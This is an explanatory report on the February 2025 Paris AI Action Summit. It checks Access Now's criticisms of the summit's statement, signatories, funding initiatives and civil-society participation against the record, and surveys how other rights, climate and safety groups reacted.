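# Access Now's criticism of the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

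## The Paris summit and what it agreed

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it. Fifty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by the Élysée, the French president's office. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign this "Paris Statement". In a press release that week, the digital-rights group Access Now called the summit a missed opportunity for AI governance centred on human rights.

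Access Now works for people and communities at risk, mostly activists, journalists and human rights defenders. A group of technologists started it in 2009, around the time of the Iranian election, to get people back online while their government was blocking the internet. It now has more than 130 staff and registered offices in Belgium, Costa Rica and the United States. It runs a round-the-clock digital security helpline in nine languages, makes grants to frontline groups, campaigns on policy and convenes RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology. Its funding comes from foundations, development agencies, companies, individuals and other civil society organisations. It is a tax-exempt nonprofit under US law.

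### From safety to "action"

The Paris summit was the third in a series that the British government began in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a small meeting about the dangers of the most advanced models. According to HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*, 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration there. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where AI companies made voluntary public commitments on safety that had no legal force.

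France made the summit larger and changed its subject. Bletchley had a cap of 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100. "Action" replaced "safety" in the name, and in practice it meant the adoption of AI, as Laura Caroli wrote in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. According to GZERO's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025), the US vice president told the hall that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Although safety was no longer what the leaders were there for, several side events dealt with loss of human control over advanced systems. About a week before the summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts had also published the first International AI Safety Report.

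Preparation for the summit had five work streams: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* says that more than 700 stakeholders took part in the working groups and that the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations.

During the week of the summit, Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France. More than 60 European companies and investors pledged €150 billion, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, added €50 billion, bringing that total to €200 billion. These were all pledges, to be spent over several years. By comparison, Current AI, the summit's main public-interest venture, opened with $400 million, less than half of one percent of the French figure.

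### The Paris Statement, paragraph by paragraph

The Statement has six numbered paragraphs. A footnote to its title limits the Statement to civil applications of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". A separate text covers military AI. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this text favours restrictions on fully autonomous weapons.

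Paragraph 1 of the summit statement is a preamble that lists who attended and the principles they met under, which were science, "solutions" with a focus on open AI models, and policy standards. In paragraph 2, the signatories credit the summit with an inclusive approach that should make AI safe, ethical and "human rights based". They also stress that developing countries urgently need help to build their own AI capacities.

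Most of the substance is in paragraph 3. After a roll call of existing initiatives, from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to the G7's Hiroshima process, come six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, while avoiding market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
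- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- international cooperation on governance

The declaration then lists three actions, each worded differently. "Founding members have launched" a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, to support public-interest projects and make them less fragmented. On energy, the signatories report that they have held a discussion, and they welcome an observatory at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. On jobs, they "recognize the need" to learn more about AI's effects through a network of observatories. The French translation, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is a little stronger on energy, with the discussion leading to "creating" the IEA observatory, where the English has only "welcoming" it.

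In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories recognise the need for multistakeholder dialogues involving governments, companies, researchers and civil society. They underline the need for a "global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, human rights law, gender equality and intellectual property. They also reaffirm a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

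The final version of the summit's statement weakened the text of 7 February by dropping a reference to mapping AI governance. The earlier text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), said that participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, the signatories only take note of "efforts and discussions" in other forums. The mapping was the job of the summit's governance working group. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a separate statement by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, reports that the group met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations.

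Paragraph 5 covers safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there" and promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. They add no safety commitment of their own. Paragraph 6 lists upcoming meetings.

The Statement does not oblige anyone to do anything. The only initiative it launches outright is the public-interest platform, which belongs to the nine founding members listed in a footnote (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) rather than to all the signatories. The closest it comes to a promise from everyone is its language about continuing existing work and starting the two UN processes. It sets no deadline, budget or reporting duty, provides for no body to check progress, and places no duties on companies. "Human rights"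 appears in two sentences, once as a quality that the summit's approach will make possible and once in the list of subjects for reflection, and neither sentence commits a government to a particular step.

EU governments explicitly treated the Statement as non-binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), under the heading "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument), records that all member states had agreed to let the Commission endorse the Statement for the Union. Italy voted in favour but attached a reservation four days before the public-interest platform's launch, saying it would decide later whether to join because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

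### Who signed and who refused

The list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Japan and South Africa, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's French version matches it. The Élysée's first English release had 73 numbered entries, with Estonia listed twice and Cambodia missing. Fifteen of the entries were for organisations, some of them civil society groups. The later list keeps only two of the 15, the African Union Commission and the EU (first entered as the European Commission).

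Press counts of the signatories vary as a result. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* counts 60 countries, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* counts 61. Some of these totals probably include the two regional bodies. Late signatures could explain others, since Deccan Herald reported that the Élysée had said more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI*, from 13 February 2025, counts 61 countries plus the two regional bodies.

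The UK's stated reasons for refusing to sign were not very specific. In February a government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the text but that it lacked enough "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. In March the AI minister attributed the refusal to a failure to agree on all parts of the declaration, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025). In April Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted removed. The science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange, *AI* (2025). In July another minister answered a similar question from Lord Effingham with a letter that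 repeats the February explanation almost word for word (Twycross, 2025). None of these public answers identifies a sentence that the government objected to.

The complaint about national security is also slightly odd. It may have meant military uses, but the Statement deliberately excluded those, and the footnote presents that as the practice of the earlier summits, including the British one. The complaint is stronger if it meant civil dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, which the text does not specifically address.

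The Law Gazette noted that the US government gave no formal reasons for not signing. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Vance warned in his speech that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry and said that American AI must stay free from "ideological bias". But the Statement regulates nothing, so the speech explains the administration's general attitude better than its objection to this text. Caroli's account addresses the text more directly, saying that the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

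Although the UK refused to sign the Statement, Clark told Parliament that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's impact on the workforce. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that the UK also declined the workforce agreement. Clark's answer is the better evidence because, as a minister, she was describing her own government's signatures.

### Current AI and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

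The public-interest platform in paragraph 3 became Current AI. Its founder, Martin Tisné, was also France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. He ran the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Current AI's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists the core partners as the AI Collaborative, the French government, Google, Salesforce and three American foundations (MacArthur, Ford and Patrick J. McGovern). Current AI was meant to offer an alternative to large technology companies' AI, but Google and Salesforce were among its main backers.

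Current AI started with $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The release does not list how much each funder pledged. Current AI planned to spend the money in three areas: access to good datasets in fields such as health and education, open standards and tools, and accountability, which covers auditing and public engagement. Tisné saw data as a bigger bottleneck than computing power. He told Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, that governments hold much of the useful data and the public cannot easily access it.

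Nine is the safest figure for the number of governments behind Current AI, though its own documents give different numbers. The text of the launch release says "eight governments", but the list at the end has nine country partners: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The two figures are consistent if the eight exclude France, which is how Kahn counted. The version that Current AI sent out over a newswire the same day says ten. The tenth is probably India, which adopted a charter of principles for public-interest AI with those nine countries that day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported eleven governments, and its list has Slovakia where the official ones have Slovenia.

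Current AI's legal form is also unclear from the launch. Kahn called it a foundation that would make grants, Current AI called itself a partnership, and Tisné's biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French research group, says he founded an "association". If that is meant in the French legal sense, Current AI was a nonprofit body that needed no endowment to exist, and "foundation" describes its grant-making more than its legal form. Either way, much of the organisation was set up after the announcement. Current AI (2025) presented an interim committee in May and was advertising for its first chief executive in July.

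The Coalition for Sustainable AI is looser still. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for digital technologies) led it. *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's launch announcement, lists 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, and ten supporting governments. The ten include Britain but not the United States, though the American companies Nvidia, IBM, AMD and Salesforce joined. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which run many of the world's largest data centres, are not listed.

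The stated aim was to give the environment a place in AI debates comparable to that of security and ethics, through "dialogue and ambitious collaborative initiatives". The most tangible product at launch was a roadmap for technical standards on measuring AI's environmental impact, developed by more than 30 public and private partners. The ministry announced no budget or legal entity for the Coalition, and no binding targets for members' energy or water use.

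## What Access Now said, checked against the record

Access Now's press release, *AI Action Summit: a missed opportunity for human-rights centered AI governance*, starts with Google, which had revised its AI guidelines a week before the summit closed. Access Now took the change as evidence of an urgent need for "robust global AI governance and accountability frameworks". It wrote that calls for deregulation and "innovation at all costs" dominated the international debate instead.

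Access Now then credited the French government with convening the summit at a crucial time for democracy and digital rights, and thought that the Paris Statement "had the right intentions". It welcomed Current AI, a new fund, as a way to build AI that is geographically inclusive, transparent and accountable, and to counter private monopolies. It also asked the fund to support digital-rights movements and prioritise marginalised groups. This welcome is slightly at odds with the opening paragraph, because Google was one of Current AI's core partners, which Access Now did not mention. Access Now may also have had an interest in asking for this support, since money for digital-rights movements could reach it or the groups it works with.

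The rest is criticism. Access Now regretted that the summit had focused on rapid innovation rather than centring human rights and the people AI harms. It argued that the outcome fell below standards already agreed at the UN, that too few civil society groups were invited, and that the Coalition for Sustainable AI was weak from the outset. It ended by asking governments for "meaningful action".

### "Devoid of tangible action"

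Access Now wrote that the Paris Statement was "devoid of tangible action due to current geopolitics". Taken literally, this is wrong. The Statement records the launch of Current AI, a $400 million venture that Access Now itself welcomes in its next paragraph. Both the venture and, on a smaller scale, an observatory on AI's energy use are tangible actions.

The claim is much stronger if it refers to human rights. Access Now's sentence names three aims for AI, which are to centre it on human rights, transparency and environmental sustainability. The observatory and the platform partly address transparency and sustainability, but nothing in the text does the same for human rights. Judging by the title of the press release, this gap mattered most to Access Now.

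Access Now's explanation, "due to current geopolitics", is harder to support. The Council of the European Union had circulated the earlier text before the summit opened, so Vance's speech in Paris cannot explain much of the wording, though earlier pressure might. Diplomats sometimes soften a text to try to win over a reluctant government, but Access Now did not name a government or any passage that had been removed.

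### The comparison with the UN General Assembly

Access Now's clearest factual error is the word "prohibit". It wrote that several General Assembly resolutions of the previous 18 months had applied human rights and humanitarian law to the whole life cycle of AI, and that they "prohibit" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

The quotation that follows "prohibit" in the press release comes from UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). In paragraph 5, the Assembly "calls upon" states, and other stakeholders where applicable, to "refrain from or cease the use of" such systems. The Assembly set no penalty for ignoring this request and appointed no one to decide which systems it covers. A stronger verb would not have bound states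 either, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

Access Now knew this, because in 2024 it joined eight other groups in a statement, Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*, which quotes the line correctly and describes the resolution as "non-binding" and without an enforcement mechanism. The nine groups also urged states to ban some technologies, such as emotion recognition. They would hardly have asked for that if they had thought the resolution already prohibited AI that violates human rights. Access Now therefore probably chose the word "prohibit" carelessly.

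The comparison still holds after the correction. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed it, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. In Paris, the signatories acknowledged "the United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" in a list of existing initiatives but did not repeat the Assembly's request to stop using AI that violates human rights. They also left out practical measures the Assembly encouraged, such as risk assessment before deployment, human oversight, and redress for people harmed by automated decisions.

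The text that governments signed in Paris was weaker on human rights than the one they had accepted in New York eleven months earlier. The United States and Britain had both sponsored the New York text but refused to sign the Paris one.

The UN text was not a demanding standard, though. It is mainly about development, and the Assembly qualified many of its measures with "where appropriate" and references to national priorities. The nine groups themselves complained in 2024 that the resolution gave human rights too little weight in its treatment of the UN's development goals.

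Access Now did not name the resolutions it had in mind. The 2024 joint statement recommends reading 78/265 alongside resolution 78/213 and the Assembly's regular resolution on digital privacy. Three texts from the right period are plausible candidates:

- **Resolution 78/213**, the UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023). The Assembly recognised the need to protect human rights through the entire life cycle of digital technologies. It also recognised that certain applications "are not compatible with international human rights law", but did not ask anyone to stop using them.
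- **Resolution 79/175**, the UN General Assembly's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2024). Here the Assembly repeated the "refrain from or cease" language in a milder form. It "encourages" states to stop such uses "unless and until" adequate safeguards exist.
- **Resolution 79/239**, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). This is probably where Access Now found its reference to humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The Assembly affirmed that humanitarian and human rights law apply throughout the life cycle of military AI.

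The military resolution is a poor fit for Access Now's argument. Access Now wrote of "consensus standards", but the UN's voting record shows that the resolution passed by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions. It also excludes civilian AI, the only kind the Paris Statement covers.

### Who was invited and who spoke

Access Now acknowledged that it had attended the main summit along with some of its partners, particularly from the EU. It objected that few civil society organisations, and especially few representing the global majority, had been invited to the official event. It added that the summit "seemingly prioritized" speakers from technology companies.

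There are few figures to test this with. The organisers' figures mostly describe the preparations, and they combine civil society with other groups. The French foreign ministry counted more than 800 participants in contact groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024, but these included public bodies, companies and researchers as well as NGOs. The 800 organisations listed as consulted in the press kit also include companies.

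The governance working group is an exception in the organisers' favour. According to the count Singh and Verdier gave, civil society made up about a fifth of its members, more than technology companies did.

The organisers also ran a public consultation in October and November 2024. Tech Policy Press' *The Paris AI Action Summit* reports that they promised to publish the contributions and present them to Anne Bouverot, the president's special envoy. Some civil society groups valued the consultation. Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025), an appeal the French think tank launched with more than 40 experts, said it had shown the worth of involving civil society.

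But the same appeal contains some of the best evidence for Access Now's complaint. When it came out on 5 February, five days before the summit, its signatories still did not know which civil society groups would be invited or what those groups could do there. Such short notice would have been hardest on organisations outside Europe, whose staff may need visas and have further to travel.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, found that industry speakers at the summit "notably outnumber" civil society leaders and that the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability. EFF campaigns on many of the same issues as Access Now, so its impression of the balance calls for some caution, but its claim about the missing panels is more specific. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, had two staff members in Paris and posted that "(some)"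 civil society representatives were there. That fits Access Now's remark about its European partners.

The complaint about the global majority applies more to organisations than to governments. India co-chaired the summit, and several other global majority governments helped found the public-interest platform. TEDIC, a digital-rights group in Paraguay, found the African Union's presence notable but Latin America largely absent. It wrote that Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica attended but had minimal effect on the agenda. TEDIC also noted a lack of civil society organisations, but it supported this by quoting Access Now's press release, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

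Some evidence weighs against Access Now's criticism. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* includes an account by Laura Kupe, who helped host an official side event on global majority countries' work on trustworthy AI. The people quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* broadly agreed that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI. Paris was also much larger than Bletchley, so more civil society representatives may have attended than at any earlier summit, even if companies were more prominent.

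Access Now was probably right about the main event, but its complaint is a poor description of the preparations. *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), an analysis from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, similarly concludes that hosting brought France prestige but that direct engagement with stakeholders would have been more constructive. Access Now hoped that later organisers would do better. At the next summit, in Delhi in 2026, the hosts let in the general public but kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*.

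### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

Access Now described the Coalition as "a non-binding instrument without financial commitment". This is accurate. The Coalition's organisers had stated in its founding paper that membership involved no binding or financial commitment.

The Coalition was even looser than Access Now's description suggests. Its organisers planned for a small secretariat to list projects run by others, publicise them among members and promote the topic at international meetings. They did not intend the Coalition to set up working groups or start projects itself. Members endorsed a "shared vision" but did not have to endorse anything on the list. The vision favours standard measures of AI's environmental impact and public reporting by companies, but does not require any member to measure or report anything.

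Access Now complained of a "lack of action and accountability". The complaint about accountability is fairer than the one about action. Besides the IEA observatory and the standards roadmap, the founding paper lists an inventory of research and a competition to build energy-efficient models. These projects were action of a kind, but almost all of them produced information, though better measurement could make later rules easier to write.

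Access Now also accused institutions of underplaying the AI industry's role in the climate crisis. Two versions of the founding paper lend this some support. In one, the organisers expected AI's environmental footprint to grow "exponentially" and warned that, if left unchecked, it could undermine global climate goals. The other omits both the word and the warning. It is probably the later version, because it names the two UN agencies as France's partners, as the launch announcement did. But both versions include an admission that AI in its current form may harm the environment overall.

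### Google's principles

Google did drop the pledges that Access Now had in mind, but they were narrower than the press release implies. In Google's 2018 principles, the company listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

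On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of excluded AI uses, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day. Access Now wrote that the old guidelines had "prevented" the use of Google's AI for surveillance and for developing weapons. But Google had ruled out surveillance only when it broke accepted norms. It had also said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The list had no legal force, and Google's *AI Principles*, an earlier document with the same exclusions, includes a note that the list "may evolve".

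The new text still refers to human rights. Quartz quotes a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align Google's work with, among other things, widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But Google removed the flat exclusions and now weighs whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks in each case. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, the company cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, but did not mention the pledges it had dropped. The revised principles were still guiding its work a year later, according to Google (2026).

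The episode shows the weakness of voluntary commitments, since Google could withdraw its pledges whenever it liked. But it is a poor example of what went wrong in Paris, because even a much tougher text would have left Google free to work on weapons if it were limited to civil uses, as the Paris Statement was. The signatories could, however, have addressed surveillance by police or private companies.

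Access Now could have replied that the Statement's scope was itself a fault, though it did not argue this in the press release. In the 2024 joint statement, it and the other groups had objected to separating military from civilian AI at all, partly because some systems serve both purposes.

### The call for binding rules in *Le Monde*

In its press release, Access Now asked for "frameworks", "safeguards" and "meaningful action" but did not specify what legal force they should have. It did not demand a treaty or a new law, and it used "non-binding" only to describe the Coalition.

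The demand for binding rules appears in an op-ed that Access Now signed in *Le Monde*. The op-ed came out on 5 February, before the summit opened, and the European Civic Forum published it in English as *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025). The lead signatories were Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and two other French groups, and more than 100 organisations supported it in all. Access Now was almost certainly referring to this op-ed when it wrote that civil society had asked the summit to address a "system of exploitation".

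The op-ed's signatories started from harms that already exist. They cited an Austrian employment service algorithm that would not direct women towards IT jobs, the profiling of welfare claimants in France, Denmark and the Netherlands, and an American tool that rated Black defendants "high risk" twice as often as white ones. They argued that removing the bias would not be enough, because predictive tools draw attention away from deeper changes, such as prison reform.

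Access Now then extended its criticism to the whole AI supply chain. Data centres use large amounts of electricity, cobalt mining pollutes water and fuels conflict, and Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour labelling toxic content for OpenAI. Most of the people harmed live in the Global South, while most of the companies that profit are based elsewhere.

The op-ed bases its case for binding rules on the limits of the EU's AI Act. The signatories thought the Act was too weak on surveillance and predictive policing. They also pointed out that it stops at the EU's borders, although European companies profit from exporting surveillance technology. If the harms are global, they reasoned, rules for one region cannot be enough, and "true progress lies in binding frameworks". They did not say who would write or enforce such rules, so the op-ed offered no proposal that the Paris negotiators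 could have adopted.

The signatories also called the potential existential risks of AI "a distraction", because the technology already harms vulnerable people. Present harms are a good reason to act now, but they are not evidence that future harms are unlikely or unimportant. To support their claim, the signatories would need evidence that attention to extreme risks takes time or money away from current ones, and the op-ed has none. Such evidence would have been hard to find in Paris, where investment and adoption had already pushed safety off the leaders' agenda. Binding rules could also address both concerns, for example by requiring companies to test their systems and answer for the damage they cause.

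Access Now did not repeat the "distraction" claim in its press release. Some of the op-ed's signatories were also willing to work with people who held the opposite view. Representatives of Renaissance Numérique, AlgorithmWatch and Avaaz, which all backed the op-ed, signed the appeal on civil society participation that appeared the same day. So did a co-founder of PauseIA, a French group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI because of the catastrophic risks.

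## How other civil-society groups judged the summit

Many people besides Access Now called the summit a "missed opportunity", but they disagreed about what it should have done. Rights and environmental groups wanted governments to limit the harm that AI already does. Safety campaigners wanted governments to prepare for catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or escapes human control. A smaller set of organisations signed the Paris Statement or thought Britain should have signed it.

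### Rights, climate and corporate power

Amnesty International's *AI Action Summit must meaningfully center binding and enforceable regulation* (2025) has most of the same complaints as Access Now's press release but is clearer about the remedy. Damini Satija, who directs Amnesty's work on technology and human rights, made the statement before the summit opened, so she was judging the preparations. She called civil society's part in the main programme "wholly inadequate" and criticised the organisers for not supporting human rights advocates who needed French visas. If she was right about the visas, the hosts could easily have fixed part of the problem. Amnesty also wanted rules with no loopholes for police, border or national security agencies.

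*In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025), by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, describes the Statement's language on rights as "weak and generic". The group also argued, as Access Now's press release did not, that the summit focused mostly on AI deployed by companies, although some of the most serious risks come from public bodies that use it in policing, welfare and migration. The Statement's wording supports this, since it covers jobs, energy and development but mentions none of those three areas. ARTICLE 19 also argued, plausibly but without giving examples, that human rights safeguards would help innovation by sparing companies costly legal trouble later.

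The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was mainly concerned with economic power. Its directors, Kak and Myers West, attended as delegates and strongly supported France's efforts to build public-interest AI. But they expected those efforts to fail unless governments also confronted a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". A handful of companies control the infrastructure and the routes to customers, so they can capture much of the value of what others build. This is a serious problem for Current AI, which had money but no power over the market. Kak and Myers West also thought talk of a global AI race helped these companies by narrowing the choices governments would consider.

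EDRi blamed European governments more directly. It accused France, encouraged by the European Commission's "de-regulation agenda", of ignoring the harm AI does to people and the environment.

The Paraguayan group TEDIC called the Statement more symbolic than practical. It also listed Argentina, Colombia, Peru and several Caribbean countries as signatories, but none of them is on the official list. Only four Latin American governments signed (Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay), which strengthens TEDIC's complaint about the region's absence. TEDIC quoted Derechos Digitales, which said that most representatives came from Europe and North America and that this let the Global North set AI's priorities. Derechos Digitales wanted Latin American governments, civil society and academics to agree on a common agenda.

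AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, would not join the Coalition for Sustainable AI. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, its directors, Müller and Spielkamp, wrote that the Coalition would "merely feign resolve" on climate because its founding document contained no enforceable obligations. They said AlgorithmWatch did not generally take part in "window-dressing", at least until it had proof that such an initiative deserved its name. Membership cost nothing, but the Coalition was not meant to run projects of its own, so critics who joined in the hope of improving it would have had little to influence. Müller and Spielkamp welcomed Current AI and found it encouraging that some of the money was going there.

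### The "Within Bounds" demands

AlgorithmWatch preferred what its directors called a "very different 'coalition'", the groups behind a joint statement on AI's environmental limits. Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, written with four other organisations, appeared a few days before the summit. More than 100 groups signed it, including Access Now, Amnesty, AI Now, EDRi and TEDIC. It has 15 demands under five headings:

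- **Phase out fossil fuels.** Data centres should run on new, locally produced renewable power, and technology companies should end contracts that help the oil and gas industry explore and drill.
- **Computing within limits.** Governments should put caps or moratoria on data centres' energy demand. Where power is scarce, schools, hospitals and households should come first.
- **Responsible supply chains.** Companies should use only renewable energy across their supply chains by 2030 and make sure that mining for their raw materials does not harm local communities.
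- **Equitable participation.** Affected communities should have a say well before a project starts, and governments should stop criminalising climate protest.
- **Transparency.** Operators should publish the water and electricity use of each data centre, and disclose the expected impacts before they build.

The Coalition's interest in measurement and reporting overlaps with the fifth demand but has little to do with the other four. The second demand, for a cap, also conflicted directly with France's pitch to investors. Macron told the summit that they could "plug, baby, plug" into the country's available electricity, much of it nuclear, and rewording the Statement would not have reconciled that offer with a cap.

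The signatories were less convincing on nuclear power, which they called "largely a dangerous distraction". They argued that small modular reactors take a long time to build and that restarting closed plants, such as Three Mile Island in the United States, is risky, but neither objection applies to the reactors France already runs.

### The complaint about safety

Safety campaigners measured Paris against the two earlier summits. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which an advanced model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, a newsletter article that published a draft of the Statement dated 30 January, the draft had no thresholds and no plan for developing them. This is the safety camp's best evidence because governments had set the goal themselves. However, the Seoul promise was weak,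 since governments had described the proposals only as an "ambition".

The draft is almost word for word the same as the final Statement, so early reactions to it still apply. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". This slightly exaggerates, because the signatories did promise to keep working on AI's risks to information integrity. But Miotti was mainly worried about superintelligent systems, which the Statement does not address.

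Computer scientist Stuart Russell was harsher, calling the failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

The organisers had left these risks out deliberately. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had dismissed them as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. This was hard to reconcile with the International AI Safety Report, which France and about 30 other countries had supported. *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (Wildeford, 2025) summarised the report as finding that the future course of AI is uncertain but the evidence of emerging dangers is real, including AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks. Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, complained that the summit had reduced the report to one of many side events.

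The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments, responded most strongly. On 6 February it thanked Macron for the summit's "clear focus on Action" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). After seeing the Statement, it called on countries not to sign, according to Caroli's analysis for CSIS.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* that the text failed to build on earlier safety commitments and had "no tools" for holding technology companies responsible for harm. In UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025), the Institute compared safety work to making sure "the roof doesn't fall in on us". Marcus did see promise in the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which AlgorithmWatch had rejected,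 and in Current AI, provided it got enough support and stayed independent.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, partly through outside evaluators. His first priority, however, was for democracies to lead in AI, including by governing the supply of chips. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that because it is an American company competing with Chinese ones.

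### Signatories and supporters

Three well-known nonprofits appear in the Élysée's first English list of signatories: the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group; BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations; and Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society together. BEUC and Partnership on AI both spoke well of the Statement after the summit. CDT does not appear to have published its reasons for signing.

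BEUC (2025), which had sat on the summit's steering committee, said the signatories had "rightly recognized" that AI must be inclusive and open, with an approach centred on people and their rights. Its director general, Agustín Reyna, spoke to world leaders at Macron's dinner in the Élysée and argued that regulation can steer innovation towards public benefit. BEUC had said only "a handful" of civil society representatives would attend the dinner. Reyna's article about the dinner also called for enforcement.

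BEUC clearly did not regard the Statement as a substitute for law. The day after the summit closed, the European Commission dropped its proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, a decision BEUC lamented in *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files* (2025). TEDIC, which had a much lower opinion of the Statement, also criticised the withdrawal. *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in July BEUC and CDT's European office joined Access Now and dozens of other groups in warning the Commission not to reopen or delay the AI Act. So these signatories and critics wanted similar laws, at least in Europe, though they disagreed about whether the Paris text was worth endorsing.

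Partnership on AI was more satisfied. It had asked governments to involve the public, invest in open research, support workers and make national systems for checking AI compatible with one another. It said the Statement addressed most of these requests and called the 60 governments' signatures a "positive and inclusive signal". The Statement does cover the first three requests, at least as general aims, but contains very little on the fourth. The requests were close to the summit's own themes, and the group had a seat on the steering committee, so its approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

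Partnership on AI pointed to one result that the critics mostly overlooked. Companies at the summit made a pledge on AI in the workplace that, though voluntary, includes protections for data workers across global supply chains. The *Le Monde* op-ed had raised the treatment of these workers.

Two other organisations that were not on the list defended parts of the Statement. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) mainly criticises the British government. The fact-checking charity thought that refusing to sign put Britain's reputation for trustworthy AI at risk, and it wanted ministers to do more about AI-generated misinformation.

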